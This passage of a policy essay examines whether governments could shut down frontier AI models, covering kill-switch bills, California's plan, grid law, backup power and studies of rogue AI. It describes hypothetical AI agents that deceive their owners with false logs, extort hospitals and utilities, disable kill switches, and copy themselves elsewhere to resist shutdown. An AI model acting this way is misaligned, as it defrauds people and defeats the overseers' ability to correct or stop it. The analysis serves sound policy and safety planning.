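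The bill also leaves unclear how much Anthropic must be able to stop by itself. A covered entity needs the technical ability to stop inference of a covered technology "of such covered entity", but Anthropic has no access to the accounts in which Amazon runs Claude. This could mean that Anthropic would need a remote switch inside Bedrock, or that each company would be responsible only for the copies it runs. Under the second reading, which fits the current arrangements better, DHS would have to send separate orders to Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

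### What the bill could do abroad

The bill does not limit the shutdown duty to copies in the United States. If DHS ordered Amazon to stop a model, the order could presumably cover every copy Amazon runs, including those in Europe and Asia. Amazon might object that American courts normally presume a law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. DHS could reply that it was ordering an American company to act, and that the company's staff could comply without leaving the country.

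The bill explicitly mentions other countries only once, where it would let DHS conduct investigations abroad "consistent with applicable law". An inspector would still need the owner's consent or Germany's help to enter a data center in Frankfurt. DHS would probably check model copies abroad through records and telemetry supplied by the company under investigation.

A foreign developer could also be a covered entity if it earned enough from a sufficiently large model, but the United States would have trouble collecting fines from a company with no American assets.

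### Where the bills stand

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair eight days earlier, wanted to pass the bill before the old Congress ended. If that fails, someone will have to reintroduce it in January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI safety laws and sees some interest in both parties. But it considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Republicans hold the White House.

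Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch. On 16 September he asked the Senate to speed it up by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy would leave it to the companies to use the switch, so his bill wouldn't let any government order a shutdown.

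Two other House bills would let the government keep a model off the market. The FRONTIER Act would let it halt the deployment of higher-risk models, according to the newspaper column *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026), which doesn't explain how this would work. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review models before release. The review could take up to 60 days, and the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. A review that long is too slow for an emergency, but a model that hasn't been released should have far fewer copies to find.

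### California's plan

California could matter more than most countries because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters there. A state order requiring Anthropic to stop serving Claude could affect users around the world.

California doesn't have the power to order a shutdown yet. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order in September, but it only asked officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

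The experts' report recommends authorizing the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would also need independently verified shutdown plans. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes the proposed mechanism as several layers of intervention rather than an on-off switch.

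Under the federal bill, DHS could order a shutdown only after an incident, whereas California could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. But California's power would apply when companies refuse to contain the problem themselves, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, while DHS wouldn't have to wait for a refusal.

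A California order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and they would have to lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what went wrong.

The plan also covers hosts, which the federal bill does not mention by name. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports, in Arabic, that developers would have to coordinate their shutdown plans with cloud companies. Independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The experts concede that models already on independent servers are hard to disable.

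On 23 November, California Governor Newsom asked legislators to pass an AI safety law within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). By 1 December the timetable had slipped. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that he was planning a second executive order so that agencies could start preparing for the new laws. His successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably have to decide whether to call a special session. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law".

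Congress could still block parts of California's plan. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding obligations on audits, incident reports and transparency about risks. That would affect several parts of the plan, but not shutdown orders. One of the act's sponsors released a summary on 19 November under which states could keep stricter laws, but new bill text had not appeared a week later.

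### Objections and replies

Paul objected that a broad mandate would reach ordinary uses of AI. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. Under Lieu's bill, a doctor's office wouldn't have to build anything, because it would fall far below the revenue threshold. But its software could still stop working if it depended on a model that DHS had shut down. The provision for moving services to an earlier version would partly address this, and in June many of Fable 5's users could switch to Opus 4.8. Moving wouldn't help if the earlier version had the same fault.

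Paul also wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this because another study could add delay. The drafting problems in Lieu's bill somewhat support Paul's position, though fixing them shouldn't require a new committee.

People also disagree about who should have the power to shut a model down. A company that earns most of its revenue from a model has a strong reason to wait too long, which is an argument against Kennedy's approach. A government might use the power for other purposes. In the Pentagon dispute, a federal judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, and an official in a similar dispute might be tempted to order a shutdown. Lieu's bill requires a covered incident, a proportionate response and access to the courts. But its definition of loss of control includes a model that behaves contrary to instructions in any "high-stakes context", which,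 read broadly, could cover a common kind of error in a hospital or a bank.

The House bill would require only that a large company be able to stop its own system, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 suggests that companies can already do a good part of this. Some security specialists doubt that any kill switch is feasible. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security calls it "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the whole internet. He is right about a universal switch for all AI, especially with open-weight models in circulation.

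IT Brew also raises the possibility that an AI agent could disable the switch. The House bill would treat that as a covered incident, but DHS might then order a company to use a switch that had just failed. California's plan for regular independent tests is a better answer because the tests could reveal the weakness before an emergency.

Supporters argue that the power would help the industry, though there is little evidence for that yet. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by Lieu's office, compares it to the brakes that let cars go fast. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI makes the stronger point that no current law guarantees a developer can shut its model down. In June, the government depended on Anthropic and Amazon both having a working way to do so.

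### Counting the jurisdictions

The number of governments needed for a shutdown depends mostly on which companies cooperate. The counts below are for stopping all computation at the hosts that the developers use, assuming the US government has a valid legal power to give the order, which it may not have today, and can stop its own military's copies. The counts exclude stolen copies.

| Case | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
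|---|---|---|
| The developer complies | 1 | 1 |
| The developer refuses, but the hosts comply | 1, plus the home country of any foreign host | 1, plus the home country of any foreign host |
| The developer refuses, and so do Amazon and Microsoft | 6 to 26 | 2 to 27 |
| One host government protects the copies on its soil | No number is enough unless the operator stops them remotely | No number is enough unless the operator stops them remotely |

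An order from one government is enough to shut down a model if Anthropic complies and Amazon, Google and any other operators follow Anthropic's request. The order would have to require the operators to stop running copies of the model, because in June they only cut off access. An order from California could be enough if the state passed its proposed law and the courts upheld an order with worldwide effects.

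If Anthropic refuses, the United States could still order the companies that host Claude to act. Amazon and Google could stop the copies they operate, while Microsoft, SpaceX and the other American hosts could cut off Anthropic's access to the chips it uses. This would involve more companies, but usually wouldn't require another government's help unless a host is based abroad. For example, if the British company Nscale is running Claude and ignores a US order, Britain would have to act too.

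The number of governments needed rises sharply if the cloud hosts also refuse, because someone then has to go to the data centers in person. The higher figures assume there is a working copy of the model in every country on Amazon's and Microsoft's lists, while the lower figures assume one only where the two companies' promises require it. Both ranges include the United States, and Google could add a few countries to the count for Claude.

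A host government can refuse a shutdown even when the companies are willing. It might depend on the model for its own hospitals or army, or object to taking orders from the US government. Amazon could still send a stop command from the United States, and the copies would probably shut down before the host government could react. But if the government had already taken control of the site and cut the connection, the model would keep running there even if the other 25 countries on the list for Claude had closed all of their sites.

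## Can the authorities stop a model if the companies do not comply?

The authorities could probably stop a model if they know where it runs and can wait for the courts, but stopping it quickly is much harder. When neither the developer nor the hosts will use their controls, officials have to deal with the sites one at a time. Colgan and colleagues conclude in an October 2026 Brown University white paper that American officials couldn't lawfully cut the power fast enough even at a single data center.

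### A rogue agent at one data center

The white paper is about loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. Colgan and colleagues exclude human misuse and ordinary breakdowns because in those cases the authorities can order an owner to act.

The main example is the mid-sized firm described earlier, which runs a licensed model in a leased part of a data center, beyond the developer's control. Over several weeks, the firm's AI agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it false logs. Nobody has a full list of the agent's credentials, so revoking them doesn't work.

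Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. In a civilizational emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. So their finding covers only what officials could do within the law, which is less than what they could physically do.

Cutting the power is the last of the white paper's six steps because it is the most disruptive and least precise. It would be needed only if the earlier steps failed. They could fail because the developer refuses or is unable to act, because the AI has compromised the developer's systems, or because people take too long to agree that they have lost control. A capable AI could cause several of these failures at once, for instance by deceiving the people in charge.

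Just before cutting the power, officials could try to make the data center's operator switch off the machines, but the operator may be unwilling, hard to reach or compromised. They could also order network companies to disconnect the site, but that would involve many private companies, and a single missed connection would leave the site online. Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers for this unsuitable, untested or both. The model would also keep running after disconnection, as it probably did when Azure's West US region dropped off the network in July.

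### Why officials can't just call the power company

The main problem is legal, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). The people who wrote American electricity law didn't foresee that the authorities might urgently need to disconnect one industrial customer, or that a computing facility could threaten people thousands of miles away.

Governments and grid operators have emergency powers over electricity, but for purposes other than shutting down an AI model. A grid operator can order utilities to cut customers off as a last resort when demand threatens to exceed supply. The federal government has used its emergency power to keep electricity flowing. *The President and the Power Grid*, a law review article, describes how the Department of Energy ordered a Michigan utility in May 2025 to keep a power plant it had planned to retire.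 An official who wanted to use powers like these against one data center would have to persuade a utility, and probably a judge, that they applied.

The physical act is easier, as the fire department showed at Amazon's damaged site in the United Arab Emirates. But the firefighters had an obvious reason to be there because the building was on fire, while a data center running a rogue agent might look normal from outside.

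Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route when a company won't shut down a model, and they call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". A court could order the data center's operator to switch off the machines and punish the operator if it refused. But officials would first have to gather enough evidence to convince a judge.

Ordinary cases against data centers move too slowly for an emergency. The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued xAI on 14 April 2026 over gas turbines that it says lack air permits. On 30 October, more than six months later, the judge refused to dismiss the case but still hadn't ruled on a request for a preliminary injunction, according to *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Regulators can be slow too. *New Jersey hits Microsoft-linked AI data center with record fine* (Morales, 2026) reports that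 the state fined a data center $1.07 million over 62 unpermitted generators and set a 45-day shutdown deadline.

These cases are about permits and pollution, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat an AI emergency. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours if the danger is clear enough. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures within about a month. A court might take anywhere from hours to about a month to rule on a shutdown, depending largely on how good the evidence was.

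Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, thinks it is still unsettled who should decide, what a kill switch would shut off, and when its use is justified.

### Backup power

Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes, including the difficulty of finding the agent, legal and institutional uncertainties, and backup power. They cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on their own power supply.

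In Virginia, groups of data centers have disconnected from the grid at the same time. About 70 did so after a transmission fault in July 2024, and about 40 switched to backup generators after another fault in February 2025. Data centers are designed to switch to backup power when their equipment detects a disturbance on the grid, and to stay on it until the supply is stable again. They would do the same if a utility cut the line on government orders.

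How long a site could last depends on its fuel. The New Jersey data center had also built an illegal 1.5-million-gallon fuel tank, according to Morales. Suppose that a tank of that size held diesel, and that each gallon produced 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which is roughly normal for a large generator. The tank would then supply 21,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 200-megawatt site for

21,000 ÷ 200 = 105 hours,

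or a little over four days. Most sites probably store less fuel than that. But since an operator in a hurry might be able to start a copy elsewhere within a couple of hours, even a small tank could last too long.

Some data centers barely need the grid. According to the NAACP's complaint, xAI's Colossus 2 gets power from at least 27 gas turbines with at least 495 megawatts of combined capacity. The court hasn't yet tested those figures. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, also describes dozens of temporary turbines powering the company's expansion. Cutting the grid connection at a site like this might achieve very little. Officials would have to stop the turbines or their gas supply, which would involve another company and another set of laws.

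Disconnecting a very large site can also disturb other people's electricity supply. 404 Media reports that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when one data center disconnected from PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. Each of the Virginia events removed less than 2,000 megawatts of demand, which PJM could handle, but grid officials worry about losing 3,000 or 5,000 at once. The 44 invented sites in the earlier example use 1,350 megawatts in total and are spread over many countries, so the risk to the grid probably wouldn't prevent a shutdown, though it is a good reason to warn the grid operator first.

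### Adding more sites and hosts

The white paper's example needs only one data center. A model like Claude runs at dozens of sites across several hosts, which makes some of the obstacles much worse but hardly affects others.

| Obstacle | What makes it grow | Ten sites, one host | Ten sites, ten hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing that the model must stop | Neither sites nor hosts, within one country | One decision | One decision |
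| Finding the copies | Mostly hosts | One company's records | Ten companies' records |
| Getting court orders against hosts | Hosts and countries | Perhaps one order | Up to ten orders |
| Cutting grid power | Sites and utilities | Up to ten utilities | Up to ten utilities |
| Stopping backup power | Sites | Ten visits | Ten visits |
| Disconnecting the network | Sites and their network companies | Every connection at ten sites | Every connection at ten sites |

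The legal work depends mainly on the number of companies, because a court can order one company to act at all the sites it controls. If Amazon ignored a court order, officials would have to visit each of its regions even though one company runs them all, so the physical work depends on the number of buildings.

The chance of missing a site also grows. Suppose that officials have a 95 percent chance of closing any given site on the first attempt, and that success at one site doesn't affect success at another. With eight sites, the smallest number of regions that fits the hosts' promises for Claude Opus 5, the chance of closing all of them is

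0.95⁸ ≈ 66 percent.

If three operators could stop everything, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of obeying a court order, the chance of a complete shutdown would be 0.95³, or about 86 percent. If all 44 sites of the invented network had to obey, each with the same chance, it would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 percent, and on average about two sites would stay open.

The 95 percent figure is invented, and real failures at different sites would often share a cause. If a court ruled that electricity law didn't let officials disconnect a data center, they might lose that option at every site in the country. A ruling in their favor could make the second site much easier to disconnect than the first. Officials could also go back to any site they had missed, as long as they knew about it.

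### Finding the chips

Authorities need to know where AI chips are to inspect them or shut them down. For this reason, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts chip location first in its list of technical measures. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organization that warns that advanced AI could lead to human extinction.

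Barnett and colleagues suggest several ways to locate AI chips. Governments could track shipments through manufacturers and distributors, inspect data centers periodically, or monitor them continuously. They see no technological hurdles to any of these. Concentrating the chips in a few registered data centers would take significant work. Chips that securely report their own location were the least developed option in 2025, with no working prototypes. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to start soon because it will get harder as chips spread.

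Shipment records would be most useful for finding large campuses, which are hard to hide anyway. A copy of Kimi K3 needs only 16 to 32 modern chips, so a register limited to sites with, say, 10,000 or more chips would miss many places that could run a frontier model. Even with a complete register, officials would know only which sites could run Claude. To learn which ones were running it, they would need the host's records or an inspection of the machines.

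Most of the MIRI paper is about halting AI development in an orderly way, but an appendix lists four measures for emergencies:

- Authorities would trace a rogue AI to the hardware it is running on, for instance through its internet address.
- Cloud companies, banks and online work platforms would check more carefully who their customers are, so that the system couldn't easily obtain more resources.
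- As a last resort, authorities would shut down the hardware.
- Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would have circuit breakers, so that a fault caused by an AI couldn't spread through them.

On the third measure, Barnett and colleagues distinguish between an AI confined to data centers and one that has spread to personal computers. They call shutting down the first "relatively technically straightforward". They don't know whether shutting down the second is technically possible, and they suggest research into drastic options such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid.

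Barnett and colleagues' description of a shutdown as "straightforward" is compatible with the Brown white paper, because they are assessing the technology and Colgan and colleagues are mainly assessing the law. An engineer with access to a data center can switch it off. The hard part is giving that engineer, or a police officer, the legal right to enter and do so within an hour. Backup generators and missing records are practical problems too, so the MIRI paper may make a shutdown sound a little easier than it would be.

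### RAND's options for an AI that has already spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a far worse situation. Vermeer, a scientist at the American policy research organization RAND, assumes that a rogue AI is already distributed around the world, or soon will be, that it could survive without human maintainers, and that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity and the US government. He then looks for technical measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take quickly and alone.

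The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. The resulting electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics on the ground, but each detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers. To cover a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometers of land would therefore take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

Ordinary building materials could protect much of the equipment inside, while the damage to power lines could be enormous. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the operation for an attack and retaliate.

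The second option is to shut down the internet. One way would be to stop the largest network companies from telling each other where to send traffic, but most of those companies are probably outside the United States. Another would be to disable the central servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organizations that run those servers are based in the United States. Many networks keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A third would be to physically disconnect the exchanges where networks meet. Vermeer counts more than a thousand exchanges and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and considers a complete disconnection impossible. But disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

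Any of these measures would do great harm to hospitals, banks and other services, and at best they would contain the AI without removing it. An internet shutdown could even backfire if the model runs at known hosts. Users would lose access, but the copies could keep running, and a host might no longer be able to send a stop command to its distant sites.

The third option is to release other AI programs that either find and delete the rogue AI or use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer thinks these might work better than the other two options, but they don't exist yet, and people could lose control of them too. He concludes that current tools probably can't deal with a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should plan together and focus on prevention.

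Participants in an earlier RAND exercise were similarly pessimistic. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a game in which people played senior American security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread through so many systems. They also disagreed sharply over what to do, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI.

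Both RAND studies assume from the start that the AI has spread. Neither tested whether a model running in ordinary commercial data centers can be stopped. Claude runs in many countries because Anthropic, Amazon and Google installed it there, and those companies have records of their copies and can send them commands. A rogue AI like the one Vermeer imagines would run on machines whose owners might not know it was there. Hosting a model with several cloud companies doesn't show that it has spread in this way, or that it could.

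Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers. But he suggests that where the authorities can identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centers or a region might be better than a nuclear pulse. So his study isn't evidence that nobody can switch off a model at known sites.

### "It runs in many data centers, so it cannot be turned off"

People often make this argument in a single sentence. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

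1. The model runs at many sites.
2. If one site closes, the others can keep running it.
3. Therefore, the only way to stop the model is to close each site separately.
4. Nobody can close all the sites, or at least not in time.
5. Therefore, nobody can turn the model off.

The first two premises are true of Claude and GPT. Both models run in many regions, and the outages of 2025 and 2026 never stopped either of them at every company that runs it. The sites that stay up during an outage may not have enough capacity for every customer, but the second premise requires only one working copy.

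The third premise doesn't follow from the second, because one company can withdraw a model from all of its regions. Amazon did this on Bedrock with Fable 5 in June, although that only ended customers' access. How hard a model is to shut down depends on how many independent operators it has, meaning companies or people who could each keep it running if all the others stopped. Claude appears to have three in the large commercial clouds. Adding a thirtieth Amazon region makes Claude more resistant to fires and power failures, but doesn't add an operator who could refuse a shutdown.

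The fourth premise is that the authorities could not, in practice, shut a model down. This is plausible if a government has only a few hours, no cooperation from the companies and no legal power to disconnect a data center. It is much less plausible, at least within one country, if the government has several weeks, a list of sites and a court order. Nobody has tried to close every site that runs a frontier model, so there is no direct evidence either way.

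The conclusion also treats a very expensive shutdown as if it were impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) first divides loss-of-control incidents into those in which regaining control is "extremely costly" and those in which it is "impossible". Gruetzemacher thinks an impossible case calls for immediate investment in making society harder for an AI to attack. People who mistake a costly case for an impossible one may not prepare the court papers, site lists and inspection teams that would make a shutdown feasible.

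### When counting operators isn't enough

Having only a few operators makes Claude easier to shut down only if those operators comply. If they don't, having so few becomes a disadvantage. If ten small companies each ran the model in three regions, one refusal would leave it running in three regions. If Amazon alone refused to withdraw Claude Opus 5, up to 35 regions could keep running it, and officials would again have to deal with courts, utilities and generators.

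The reply also fails when the operators are unknown or too numerous to contact, as with an open-weight model or stolen weights. The original argument is then nearly correct, but because of the number of people who have the file, not the number of data centers.

Authorities face the same difficulty with a site that a foreign government protects. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now directs a research center at Georgetown University, told Fox News that AI systems can run on computers outside US jurisdiction or without any human in charge. NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* quotes her as saying that emergency shutdowns at different layers would help with some problems but not all.

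Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an AI agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They think some agents can already move to almost any device very quickly. This claim goes much further than saying that a model runs in many data centers, and it may not hold for a whole frontier model, because each copy needs at least one server of advanced chips. An agent can be a small program that sends its questions to a model running elsewhere. The program might move easily while the model stays at the same few hosts. Stopping the model would then still disable the agent, unless the agent could switch to another model.
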